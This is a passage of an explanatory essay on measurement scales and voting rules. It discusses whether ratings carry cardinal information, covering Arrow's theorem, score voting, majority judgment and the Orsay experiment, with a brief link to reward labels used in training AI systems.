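# Do rating scales carry cardinal information? Ratings in voting and in training AI systems

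## Ratings, rankings and what a number on a scale can mean

A rating is a number, letter or word that a person picks from a fixed ordered list and gives to one option at a time, such as four stars for a hotel, a B for an essay, or 7 out of 10 for a candidate. A ranking orders the options from best to worst without showing how far apart they are. Suppose three people rate the same option 9, 5 and 5 out of 10. The sum is 19, the average is about 6.3, and the first rating is 4 points above the other two. But 19 may not be an amount of anything, and the 4 points may not match any real difference between the three people's opinions.

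A number on a scale can carry ordinal or cardinal information. Ordinal information survives any relabelling that keeps the order, so 1, 2 and 300 would do as well as 1, 2 and 3. Cardinal information concerns the relative size of differences, and most relabellings destroy it. A ranking carries only ordinal information. Ratings may carry more, but not necessarily cardinal information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which one voter calls A good and B acceptable, while another calls A good and B terrible. Both put A above B, but they have told us different things. Even so, the words don't specify how much better "good" is than "acceptable".

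### Scale types and meaningful statements

The standard vocabulary for describing scales comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it is possible to measure human sensation. After seven years of debate its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

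| Scale | Relabellings allowed | Examples | What can be compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals, race placings | Higher and lower |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | Differences |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, weight | Ratios |
| Absolute | None | Probability | The numbers themselves |

Cardinal information, in the sense used here, is what an interval scale carries. Stevens's own list had no absolute type. It began instead with the nominal scale, on which numerals are mere names, like those on football shirts, and he filed counting under ratio scales. The case of probability comes from Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*. (An "absolute rating", a term that matters later, is something else: a rating that does not depend on which other options are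 present.)

Temperature shows how the test works. If one room is at 10 degrees Celsius and another is at 20, the second number is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the same rooms are at 50 and 68, so the ratio is different, because the two scales set zero at different temperatures. Ratios of differences stay the same. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees. The order of averages also stays the same, so if one town has a higher mean temperature than another in Celsius, it has a higher mean in Fahrenheit too.

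Stevens applied this test to statistics such as the mean and the median. Suppes applied it to statements that use numbers. Such a statement is empirically meaningful only if every permitted relabelling leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. A meaningful statement can still be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* reprints a remark by the measurement theorist Fred Roberts about a man who claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. The man's claim is meaningful because it is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit.

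Race placings are harder to average. Suppose two teams of three runners compete, and the first team takes places 1, 5 and 6 while the second takes 2, 3 and 4. The second team has the better average place, 3 against 4. But if the first team's runners took 30, 41 and 42 minutes and the second team's took 38, 39 and 40, the first team has the better average time by more than a minute, because its winner was far ahead and placings don't record the size of the lead. Some conclusions about quantities still follow from order alone. Mayo-Wilson, in *Measured Inference* (2025), observes that if every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the first team must have the faster average.

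The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is less fragile than the mean. Stevens noted that the item at the median stays there under every relabelling that keeps the order, while the item at the mean stays there only under relabellings of the interval kind. The type of scale therefore matters to anyone who wants to average ratings. Stevens thought that most scales psychologists used were ordinal, and his 1959 classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal.

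Stevens wrote that, strictly, psychologists ought not to average ordinal data, but that doing so often led to fruitful results and a ban would probably serve no good purpose. Means taken on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps between its points are unequal. The problem is partly one of degree, so a scale with slightly uneven steps will produce slightly wrong averages, and the wrong winner only when the contest is close enough. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) makes a similar point against Stevens's followers, suggesting that some scales are neither ordinal nor interval and that the usual two-way division can lead to too much caution.

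Others reject the typology as a guide to statistics. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers were building it into statistical software without answering criticisms made since it first appeared. Mayo-Wilson calls those who reject the typology libertarians and those who follow it bureaucrats, and illustrates their disagreement with an invented survey. A chief executive asks 50 employees how satisfied they are, from 1 to 7, with the company's policies on sexual harassment. The men average 3.2, the women 2.1, and a standard test finds the difference statistically significant. The libertarian holds that the different averages prove that men and women gave different patterns of answers. The bureaucrat replies that the ratings should never have been averaged, just as one would not average "somewhat dissatisfied"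 with "very satisfied".

Mayo-Wilson's own position seems right for ratings. The libertarian is correct about the answers, but the executive wants to know about something behind them, such as attitudes or the likelihood that productive women will leave. To infer that from the answers, she needs a further premise about how answers relate to attitudes. Mayo-Wilson retells an example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus that shows how wrong such an inference can be. In a memory experiment, one group's rate of correct recall drops by about 0.25 between two tests and another group's by about 0.08, so the first group seems to forget faster. But if recall does not increase linearly with memory strength, memory strength may have dropped by 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

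In an election, officials may add up ratings simply because the law prescribes it, as a football league adds up points. The total then determines the winner without measuring anything. What the ratings mean matters once somebody claims that the winner is the option people value most, or that it beat the runner-up by a lot.

### Arrow's theorem

Rankings avoid these difficulties about size, and run into a different one. Let three people rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Majority voting between pairs therefore goes round in a circle and gives no overall order. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other method of combining rankings would do better, and set down the conditions that such a method should meet. In the form now standard there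 are five:

- The method must work for every combination of rankings that people could submit.
- Its result must always be a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must agree.
- There must be no dictator, that is, no person whose every strict preference becomes society's, whatever the others prefer.
- The social order of two options may depend only on how each person orders those two. This is Arrow's independence.

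Arrow proved that no method meets all five when there are more than two options.

The independence condition is the least obvious of the five, and the Borda count helps to explain it. With four options, each voter's first choice receives four points, the second three, and so on down to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one voter ranks the options A-B-C-D and two others rank them B-A-C-D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although all three voters still order A and B as before. This happens because Borda points come from places in a ranking, so the gap between two options depends on how many others a voter puts between them. A rating of 4 out of 10 need not depend on the other options.

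Arrow's theorem takes only rankings as inputs because Arrow held that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Even if someone could measure how strongly each person prefers A to B, nobody could say how much of one person's preference offsets another's opposite preference. He therefore left out strength of preference, and with it grades, even though a voter can call A good and B terrible without committing to any amount. Arrow came to see this late in life, and in a 2012 interview he described voters who sort candidates into classes such as good, very good and bad, and said his theorem did not include this possibility. Methods that start from ratings therefore fall outside the theorem as he stated it. Whether they meet the spirit of his independence condition is a separate question, because "independence" covers three different requirements once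 ratings replace rankings.

### Three voters and two winners

In score voting, also known as range voting or evaluative voting, the option with the highest sum or average of ratings wins. The sum and the average pick the same winner if every voter rates every option. Under the plain median rule, the option with the highest median rating wins. With an odd number of voters, the median is always a rating that somebody gave. With an even number, taking the midpoint of the two middle ratings would require averaging, which the median rule is meant to avoid. Several options can easily share a median, so majority judgment, the best-known median method, adds a tie-breaking procedure.

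The two methods can disagree even in a very small election. Here three voters rate three options from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Voter 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 19 | 16 | 4 |
| **Median** | 5 | 6 | 0 |

A wins under score voting and B wins under the median rule. B would also win a majority vote against A, since two of the three voters prefer B. A wins under score voting because voter 1 rates it 5 points above B, while the other two voters each rate B only 1 point above A. That is a decent argument for A if the gaps reflect real differences in strength of preference that can be compared across voters, but not if they only reflect how each voter happens to use the scale.

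The same problem arises when the options are answers from an AI system and the voters are the people who grade them. A reward label is a human or machine judgement of the system's output, such as a score out of 10 or a choice between two answers. Developers use these labels to train the system, often through a second model that learns from them to predict a numerical score for any output.

The conclusions people draw from such numbers rely on three assumptions. The first is that ratings do not depend on the other options. In the table above, C has no chance of winning. But if C had never been on the ballot, voters 2 and 3 might each have given A a 3 instead of a 5, because they would have had no terrible option to compare it with. B would then have won under score voting, by 16 to 15.

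The second assumption is that the steps between ratings are equal. If we relabel the 6 as an 8 for all three voters and leave the other numbers alone, the grades keep their order, since 8 still lies between 5 and 9, but B now has 20 points to A's 19. The median rule elects B either way. No order-preserving relabelling applied to all voters can make C win. C's ratings from highest to lowest are 4, 0 and 0, and A's are 9, 5 and 5, which are higher at every place, so A beats C on order alone, as in Mayo-Wilson's race.

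The third assumption is that people's scales match, and the median rule depends on this too. Perhaps voter 2 is a harsh marker, and a more typical person with the same opinions would have given every option 2 points more. A's ratings become 9, 7 and 5, B's become 4, 8 and 6, and A now has the higher median, 7 against 6. This correction doesn't change the winner under score voting, because it adds 2 to every total. But the winner under score voting can change if people's units differ in size. If one point from voter 1 expresses only a fifth as much as one point from the others, B wins by 12.8 to 11.8. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal measurements of each person's utility are not enough to escape an impossibility like Arrow's without some way to compare them between people.

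## When averages and medians of ratings satisfy independence

Supporters of score voting often claim that it satisfies independence, and opponents often claim that it doesn't. Both can be right, because "independence" can mean any of three conditions. In the definitions below, rᵢ(A) is the rating that voter i gives to option A. A profile consists of one rating from each voter for each option, and a rule turns every profile into a social order of the options.

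- Arrow's independence: take two profiles in which every voter orders A and B the same way, so that rᵢ(A) is above, below or equal to rᵢ(B) in one profile exactly when it is in the other. The rule must then order A and B the same way in both.
- Independence of the rule: take two profiles in which every voter gives A the same rating in both, and gives B the same rating in both. The rule must then order A and B the same way in both.
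- Independence of the ratings: write rᵢ(A, S) for the rating that voter i gives A when S is the set of options on the ballot. Then rᵢ(A, S) = rᵢ(A, T) whenever S and T both contain A.

Arrow's independence is stronger than independence of the rule. If nobody changes a rating of A or B, nobody changes how they order the two either, so any rule that meets Arrow's independence also meets independence of the rule. Independence of the ratings describes how voters behave, not how rules do, and it can be true of one voter and false of another in the same election.

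### What the arithmetic guarantees

Score voting satisfies independence of the rule on every profile. A's total is r₁(A) + … + rₙ(A) and B's total is r₁(B) + … + rₙ(B). The order of A and B depends only on these ratings, so if the ratings stay the same, the order does too. The median rule also satisfies independence, because A's median depends only on A's ratings. So does majority judgment, which breaks a tie by removing one median grade from each tied option and comparing what remains. Any rule satisfies independence if it gives each option a score based only on that option's own ratings and then orders the options by score.

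The proof holds however the voters chose their ratings, even if they were careless, lied, or chose every rating by comparing the options with one another.

Neither score voting nor the median rule satisfies Arrow's independence. In the earlier table, A beats B under score voting by 19 to 16. If voter 1 lowers A from 9 to 5, still above B's 4, A's total falls to 15 and B wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of A and B. The median rule also fails, because the earlier correction for a harsh marker changed its winner without changing anyone's ranking.

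Other rules for combining ratings can meet Arrow's independence only by breaking one of his other conditions, provided the scale has enough grades to express every ranking. Under independence, the social order of each pair depends only on how voters order that pair. The whole result therefore depends only on the rankings that the ratings imply, so Arrow's theorem applies.

### Stretched ratings and spoilers

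In practice, voters tend to care whether a losing candidate can change who wins merely by standing. Such a candidate is a spoiler. Independence of the rule gives a partial guarantee against spoilers. If officials strike C from every ballot after the vote and leave the other ratings alone, the order of A and B cannot change. But if C had never stood, voters might have rated A and B differently. A full guarantee also requires independence of the ratings, which means that voters give A and B the same ratings whether or not C stands. The rule then puts A and B in the same order in both cases.

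Suppose instead that all the voters stretch their ratings to fill the scale, giving 10 to the best option on the ballot and 0 to the worst, and placing the others in proportion. A voter's stretched rating for an option is 10 × (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where r is the original rating and "highest" and "lowest" are that voter's extreme ratings among the options standing. For the three voters in the table this gives:

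| | A (C stands) | B (C stands) | C | A (no C) | B (no C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 8.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Voter 3 | 8.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Sum** | 26.7 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

With A and B alone, B wins 20 to 10. When C is added, A wins 26.7 to 20, although everyone gives C 0. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Voters 2 and 3 think A is slightly worse than B and much better than C, so they rate A at the bottom of the scale when C is absent and close to the top when C is present.

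Removing C can change the winner even if voters stretch their ratings only part of the way to the ends of the scale. Suppose every voter moves a fraction t of the way from the original ratings to the stretched ones. With C on the ballot, A wins for every value of t. Without C, A's total is 19 − 9t and B's is 16 + 4t, so B wins once t is above 3/13, a little under a quarter. With other voters, the threshold could be different, or there could be none.

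The median rule elects B here whether or not C stands, but in other cases it can violate independence when voters stretch their ratings to fill the scale. In one such case, three voters rate A, B and C at (10, 0, 0), (8, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), so each already uses the whole scale. The medians are 8 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, and A wins. If C drops out and the voters stretch their ratings again, the ratings of A and B become (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 10). B then wins with a median of 10 against A's 0.

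With only two options, stretching ratings to fill the scale turns score voting into majority rule. Every voter with a preference gives one option 10 and the other 0, so an option's lead in points is ten times its lead in supporters. Voters who like both equally add the same to each total, so they don't affect the lead. The median gives the same winner if everyone has a preference, because the option that more than half the voters favour has a median of 10.

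Score voting therefore cannot always prevent spoilers if voters behave like this. Neither can any other rule that picks a winner without using chance and follows the majority when there are only two options. Take Condorcet's cycle, in which three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and suppose such a rule elects A. Two of the three voters prefer C to A, so if B had not stood, the voters would have stretched their scores and C would have won. B's presence therefore changes the winner from C to A, even though B loses. The same reasoning applies if the rule elects B or C. *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, a web page by an advocate of score voting, acknowledges the problem and says it occurs in elections with such cycles. It can also occur without a cycle, as in the table's example, where a majority prefers B to each of the others.

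Arrow used stretching to argue against adding up utilities, in the book that contains his theorem. Hillinger (2005) quotes the passage in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*. Two people give x a utility of 1, y 0.9 and z 0, and a third gives y 1, x 0.5 and z 0. Option y wins 2.8 to 2.5. Arrow then removes z, which everyone ranks last, and stretches the utilities again, so that x wins 2 to 1. He found this reversal "extremely unsatisfactory".

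Hillinger, an economist at the University of Munich, replied that Arrow had failed to consider measurement along an independent scale. If each option has a definite value between 0 and 1 for a sincere voter, the voter will report that value whatever else is on the ballot. The same is true of approval voting, in which voters give each candidate either 0 or 1. Someone who approves of every candidate in the upper half of a private scale will still approve of the same candidates when another one drops out.

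Hillinger is right that the reversal comes from Arrow's way of scaling utilities and not from adding them. But his reply assumes, without showing, that ratings don't depend on which candidates are running. A ballot marked from 0 to 1 doesn't define 0 and 1, so a voter can sincerely take 1 to mean "the best of these candidates" and will then rate them as Arrow described. Defenders of majority judgment think that verbal grades such as "good" solve this problem because their meaning is fixed. That is a claim about language and people, which no theorem about voting rules could prove.

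### Whether ratings escape Arrow's theorem

Advocates often make a stronger claim for ratings, that score voting does what Arrow proved impossible. *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem* takes a popular list of his conditions and argues that score voting meets each one. No score voter is a dictator. If every voter rates A above B, A gets the higher total. On independence, the page asserts that a voter's score for C in no way affects her scores for A and B, and concludes that nobody's rating of C can affect the order of A and B.

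That last step conflates a condition on the rule with a condition on the voter. The proof that the rule satisfies independence doesn't depend on whether a voter's score for C affects her other scores. The page's fine print is more careful and gives two wordings of the condition. In the first, somebody removes C from all the ballots. In the second, the voters vote again knowing that C has gone, and adjust their ratings. Score voting satisfies the first wording but can fail the second. "Honest utility voting", an idealised relative of score voting, would satisfy both.

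The claim that ratings escape Arrow's theorem rests on several premises, some better than others. One, that the theorem concerns only methods that start from rankings, is correct, and Arrow agreed with it in a 2012 interview. The interviewer came from the Center for Election Science, which promotes alternative voting methods, and the recording survives as *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*. Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* reproduces an exchange in which the interviewer described approval voting as a "cardinal" system and Arrow answered that this "in effect implies more information". Arrow also said that grading "changes the nature of voting". He was a little inclined to think that a score system with three or four classes was probably the best method, although it left room for manipulation.

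Arrow did not commit himself in this exchange to the view that the extra information is cardinal, which would make the difference between "good" and "very good" an amount that one can add up, though people sometimes read more into his concession.

The next premise is also correct. Arrow's conditions other than independence carry over to ratings, and averages and medians meet them. Averages and medians can be put in order, so ranking options by them never produces a cycle. Suppose everyone rates A above B and the number of voters is odd. More than half the voters rate B at its median or higher, and each of them rates A higher still, so A's median is above B's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also shows that nobody is a dictator under the median rule. For any voter who grades A above B, everyone else could give the same two grades in reverse. With at least three voters, B then has the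 higher median, against that voter's wishes.

In Arrow's framework, if everyone prefers A to B, so does society. With ratings, this guarantee is slightly weaker because it covers only preferences that people express on the ballot. If everyone slightly prefers A but gives both options an 8, the result is a tie. A finer scale makes this less likely.

Critics object that score voting does not meet Arrow's independence condition, and that its supporters have replaced the condition with an easier one. This is a fair description of what happened. The Encyclopedia says openly that it reformulates the condition for graded ballots, and the reformulated version is independence of the rule. *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem* runs into the same difficulty with a later impossibility theorem, which requires that the social order of A and B flips only if some voter changes her preference between them. The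 author was ready to claim another success for score voting, but then noticed that the order can flip when voters change only the strength of their preferences.

But replacing a condition is a fault only if the original was worth keeping. Arrow's independence condition prohibits two things. When ordering A and B, the rule may not use any information about C, and it may not use any information about A and B except which of them each person prefers. With rankings, the two prohibitions are equivalent, because a ranking reveals more about A and B only through the positions of other options. Ratings give more information about A and B without reference to other options, so a rule can obey the first prohibition while violating the second. Independence of the rule keeps the ban on using C but lets the rule use the ratings of A and B. On this view, the new condition preserves what was attractive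 in the old one, and the critics are defending a restriction that made sense only because Arrow had already excluded strength of preference.

I find this reply mostly convincing as an answer to the charge of cheating. But it does not show that ratings prevent spoilers, a conclusion people often draw from the word "escape".

### The case against Arrow's independence

Arrow gave surprisingly little justification for his condition. His main example was an election in which a candidate dies after the poll. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. According to the Encyclopedia, this example does not seem to illustrate his condition. In the example, the voters' preferences stay the same and an option disappears, whereas Arrow's condition compares two different sets of preferences over the same options. Scholars still disagree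 about whether he confused two conditions.

In a later edition he offered another defence, that society can observe preferences only among available options. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that this doesn't justify ignoring candidates who are on the ballot. In the American presidential election of 2000, it may be reasonable to rank Al Gore and George W. Bush without asking what people thought of Abraham Lincoln, but it is less obvious that we should ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was running.

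A better reason for the condition is that it stops spoilers in ranked elections. The economist Eric Maskin accepts this reason, but in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* (2022) he argues that the condition is stronger than it needs to be, because it also makes a rule insensitive to how strongly people prefer one option to another. His example uses the Borda count, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Suppose 45 of 100 voters rank three options A-C-B and the other 55 rank them B-A-C. A gets 245 points, B 210 and C 145. If the 45 voters then move C to the bottom, so that their order is A-B-C, B rises to 255 points and overtakes A, although nobody has changed their order of A and B.

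Arrow counts this as a violation, but Maskin thinks it may be a sensible response to evidence. When the 45 voters put C between A and B, they give us some reason to think that the gap between A and B is large. Maskin makes this precise by supposing that each voter's utilities for the three options are independent random draws from the same distribution. For example, if every value between 0 and 10 is equally likely, the expected gap between two options is 5 when the third lies between them and 2.5 when it doesn't.

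Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The social ranking of A and B must be the same in two profiles if every voter ranks A and B the same way in both and places the same number of options between them in both. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several standard requirements, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike.

Maskin's condition still excludes spoilers as he defines them. On his definition, C is a spoiler for B if B beats A when everyone ranks C last, but A beats B once some voters move C to first place. In his own example, though, B would beat A by 55 to 45 in a two-way contest, but A wins when C also runs, because some voters rank C second. C finishes last and is nobody's favourite, but most people would probably still call C a spoiler.

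Maskin's criticism of Arrow seems to me stronger than his remedy. If strength of preference is relevant, as he believes, it is odd to infer it from the position of a third option, C, when we could ask voters to rate the options. A rule could then use the strength of their preference between A and B without considering C. Maskin has a serious reply, however. We can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering a choice between them, but we know of no similar test for how much they prefer it. Choices between lotteries come closest, but they reveal attitudes to risk, which are not the same as strength of preference. People who know that their ratings will decide an election also have a reason to misreport them.

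### Exaggeration for strategic reasons

Strategic voting can also make ratings depend on the other options, even if voters' opinions of each candidate are stable. A voter might honestly rate A at 9, B at 7 and C at 1. If the real contest is between A and B, the most effective score ballot gives A 10 and B 0. If it is between B and C, the most effective ballot gives B 10 and C 0, even though the voter's opinion of B is the same.

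Stretching depends on which options are on the ballot, while strategic rating depends on which of them look likely to win. Each voter in the earlier table can stand for a third of a large electorate. If polls show A and B in front, voters 2 and 3 will give B 10 and A 0, voter 1 will do the reverse, and B wins by 20 to 10. If polls suggest that C might beat A, voters 2 and 3 have a good reason to give 10 to both A and B, since they rate C at 0. Voter 1 still gives A 10 and the others 0. A now wins by 30 to 20, so C's apparent chance of winning changes the result even though C gets no points in either case.

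In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that almost every method for choosing among three or more candidates is open to tactical voting, as Physics Today's *This is what democracy looks like* explains. The exceptions are plainly undemocratic, such as declaring a winner in advance. Ranked methods are therefore vulnerable too, and Borda is said to have answered a complaint about tactical voting by saying that his method was meant for honest people. In Maskin's example, the 45 voters who favour A can elect A by ranking C above B, whether or not they prefer C to B.

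In Maskin's view, ratings are distinctive because they give people a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options. Under majority rule, a voter who slightly prefers A can do no better than vote for A. Under score voting, the same voter might honestly give A 7 and B 6, but would help A more by giving 10 and 0. If everyone does this, the ratings no longer record strength of preference, and score voting becomes majority rule.

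The median rule gives voters less scope to exaggerate, because a voter who already rates A above its median cannot raise that median by rating A even higher. But voters can still sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose three voters rate A and B at (7, 6), (5, 8) and (9, 10). The medians are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins, which is the result two of the three voters prefer. If the first voter raises A from 7 to 10, A's ratings become 10, 5 and 9, its median rises to 9, and A wins.

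The two kinds of dependence are hard to tell apart from the ballots alone. A ballot of 10, 0 and 0 may come from a tactical voter, from a sincere voter who stretches their ratings to fill the scale, or from one who really thinks A is excellent and the others terrible.

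## Whether grades can have a shared, absolute meaning

For voters who stretch their ratings to fill the scale, the top grade means only "the best of these". Majority judgment relies on "good" meaning the same thing to every voter, whoever else is running. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007), Balinski and Laraki, who developed the method, start from the difference between judging something and enjoying it. A judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits.

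In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) reject utilities, or amounts of satisfaction, as the input to an election. Their example is the French presidential election of 2002. In the first round, the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, won 19.9% of the vote and the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen won 16.9%, narrowly eliminating the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, who won 16.2%. Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82.2%. Many left-wing voters who detested Chirac were delighted that he beat Le Pen, but they would have hated to see him beat Jospin. Because their satisfaction with a Chirac victory depended on his opponent, ballots that recorded satisfaction would bring back the reversals that Arrow complained of. Their opinion of Chirac's fitness for office, perhaps "acceptable" or "poor", could have stayed the same whichever opponent he faced.

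The distinction is a good one, but voters who are asked to grade a candidate's merit may grade something else. A left-wing voter who was suddenly grateful for Chirac might sincerely have given him a higher grade.

Balinski and Laraki also need the grades to form a common language. They point out that such languages already exist. When a diving judge awards 8.5, the other judges know what that means, whether or not they agree, and French schoolchildren grow up with marks such as *bien* and *passable*. Balinski and Laraki prefer words to numbers for elections, because voters who see numbers will expect officials to add them up and may therefore exaggerate.

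Grades in such a language are absolute ratings. When officials reduce such ratings to rankings, one competitor's result can reverse the order of two others. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki describe the men's event at the 1997 European figure skating championships, where judges gave each skater marks but officials used the marks only to work out how each judge ranked the skaters. Before Vlascenko skated, Zagorodniuk was second and Candeloro third. Vlascenko finished sixth, yet after his performance Candeloro was second and Zagorodniuk third. The judges had already marked both men, so the reversal came from turning marks into rankings. Voters, however, see all the candidates before they grade any of them, so the timing of an election does not keep their grade for one candidate independent of the others.

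### Why the median

Suppose that voters do share a language of grades. Nobody has shown that the step from "poor" to "acceptable" equals the step from "good" to "very good", so Balinski and Laraki look for a rule that doesn't need equal steps. Write r₁, …, rₙ for the grades that n voters give to one option, coded as numbers, and f for the rule that combines them into a collective grade. The coding is arbitrary, so relabelling the grades before combining them should give the same result as combining them first and relabelling afterwards:

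f(φ(r₁), …, φ(rₙ)) = φ(f(r₁, …, rₙ))

for every continuous relabelling φ that keeps the order. The average fails this test, since, as Stevens noted, it holds up only under relabellings of the interval kind. Balinski and Laraki prove that the only rules to pass, among those that meet some basic requirements such as treating all voters alike, are the ones that pick the grade at a fixed place in the order, such as the highest, the second highest or the middle one.

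The median grade is chosen as an option's result because it follows the majority. At least half the voters think the option deserves that grade or better, and at least half think it deserves that grade or worse. If more than half give an option the same grade, that grade is the result.

In the formula, one relabelling φ applies to every voter. Balinski and Laraki also consider giving each voter a private relabelling, φ₁ for the first, φ₂ for the second and so on. They require only that these relabellings never reverse the order of two results. No rule that meets their basic requirements passes this test, not even the median. They call this "Arrow's Impossibility". So the method's inventors hold that it needs a common language. They can drop the assumption that the steps between grades are equal only because they assume that the steps are the same for every voter.

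### Five ballots

Here five voters grade three candidates on a six-word scale that runs from "excellent" through "very good", "good", "acceptable" and "poor" to "reject".

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Excellent | Very good | Acceptable |
| Voter 2 | Good | Very good | Excellent |
| Voter 3 | Good | Poor | Excellent |
| Voter 4 | Acceptable | Good | Poor |
| Voter 5 | Poor | Reject | Acceptable |
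| **Median** | Good | Good | Acceptable |

C comes last, with a median of "acceptable", while A and B tie on "good". To break the tie, we remove one "good" from each and take the median again. A still has "excellent", "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and B has "very good" twice, "poor" and "reject". With an even number of grades, the method takes the lower of the two middle ones, which is "acceptable" for A and "poor" for B. The final order is therefore A, B, C. If the second medians had also been equal, we would have removed those too and repeated the step. Two options remain tied only if they have the same grades in the same numbers.

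Score voting, with 5 points for "excellent" down to 0 for "reject", gives C 15 points, A 14 and B 12, so C wins. But this result depends on how the points are spaced. If "good" is worth 3.6 points instead of 3, A has 15.2 points and overtakes C. Majority judgment elects A either way.

It also elects A even though a majority, voters 2, 3 and 5, prefer C to A. In *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, the economist Jean-François Laslier (2018) gives an extreme case with marks out of 20. Fifty voters give A 20 and B 11, another fifty give A 9 and B 0, and one gives A 9 and B 10. B has the higher median, 10 against 9, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. Laslier's objection is to the median itself, and it holds even if all voters understand the grades in the same way. He remarks in passing that the hypothesis of a shared understanding "can seem dubious and unverifiable".

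### The Orsay experiment

Balinski and Laraki tried to verify it. On 22 April 2007, the day of the first round of the French presidential election, they held a second vote in three of the twelve precincts of Orsay, a suburb of Paris, having told residents about it in advance. After casting their official vote, people could grade all twelve candidates in a private booth. The ballot asked them to judge "in conscience" what kind of president each candidate would be, and offered the six grades used above. A blank counted as "reject". Most people took about a minute to fill it in. Of the 2,360 official voters, 1,752 (74%) took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid.

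The three leading candidates all had a median grade of "good". With so many ballots, comparing the shares of voters who graded each candidate above and below the median breaks ties faster than removing grades one at a time.

| | Above "good" | Below "good" | Place by majority judgment | Place in the official vote, same precincts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Bayrou (centrist) | 44.3% | 30.6% | 1 | 3 |
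| Ségolène Royal (Socialist) | 39.4% | 41.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (conservative) | 38.9% | 46.9% | 3 | 2 |

Under majority judgment, Bayrou came first because he was the only candidate whom more voters graded above "good" than below it. Royal finished ahead of Sarkozy because fewer voters graded her below "good". Le Pen came fourth in the official vote but last under majority judgment, with 74.4% of voters rejecting him.

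As evidence for a common language, Balinski and Laraki compare how often voters used each word. The figures below are averages per ballot.

| Grade | 1st precinct | 6th precinct | 12th precinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Very good | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Good | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Acceptable | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Poor | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Reject | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Random samples of 50 and 100 ballots gave similar averages. The researchers also used the grades to estimate the second-round result, counting each voter for the finalist they had graded higher and splitting ties evenly. They estimated 52.3% for Royal in the three precincts, and two weeks later she received 51.3% there.

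This evidence is weaker than it looks. Large random samples from one electorate will resemble one another whatever the words mean to individuals. If half of Orsay's voters were harsh graders and half were lenient, every sample would contain roughly the same mixture. Comparing precincts is more informative because their politics differed (Royal won 47.2% of the second-round vote in the 1st precinct and 53.7% in the 6th). But the columns could also be similar because voters graded on a curve, giving their top grades to one or two candidates and rejecting four or five whoever was standing, in which case the grades weren't absolute. The second-round estimate depends only on the order of two grades on each ballot, so it would have been just as accurate if every voter had drawn the line between "good" and "acceptable" in a different place.

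About half of Orsay's voters did not stretch their ratings to both ends of the scale. Voters who did would have called their favourite "excellent", but only 52% gave any candidate that grade. Only 14% used all six grades. Those who gave no "excellent" may still have stretched their ratings part of the way, which can be enough to change a winner. Voters also had no reason to exaggerate, since the experiment elected nobody.

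The wording of the question also seems to matter. In a French poll of March 2007, 60% said that Bayrou would make a good president, but only 33% wanted him to win. People evidently distinguish between the two questions, but that doesn't show that their answer to the first would stay the same if the candidates changed. A later experiment with 1,955 participants tested this directly.

The Orsay experiment showed that ordinary voters can grade twelve candidates quickly, and that many of them give no one the top grade when no candidate impresses them. The ballots can't show whether voters share the same standards, because each grade combines what a voter thinks of the candidate with what that voter means by the word.

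### Two panels with the same opinions

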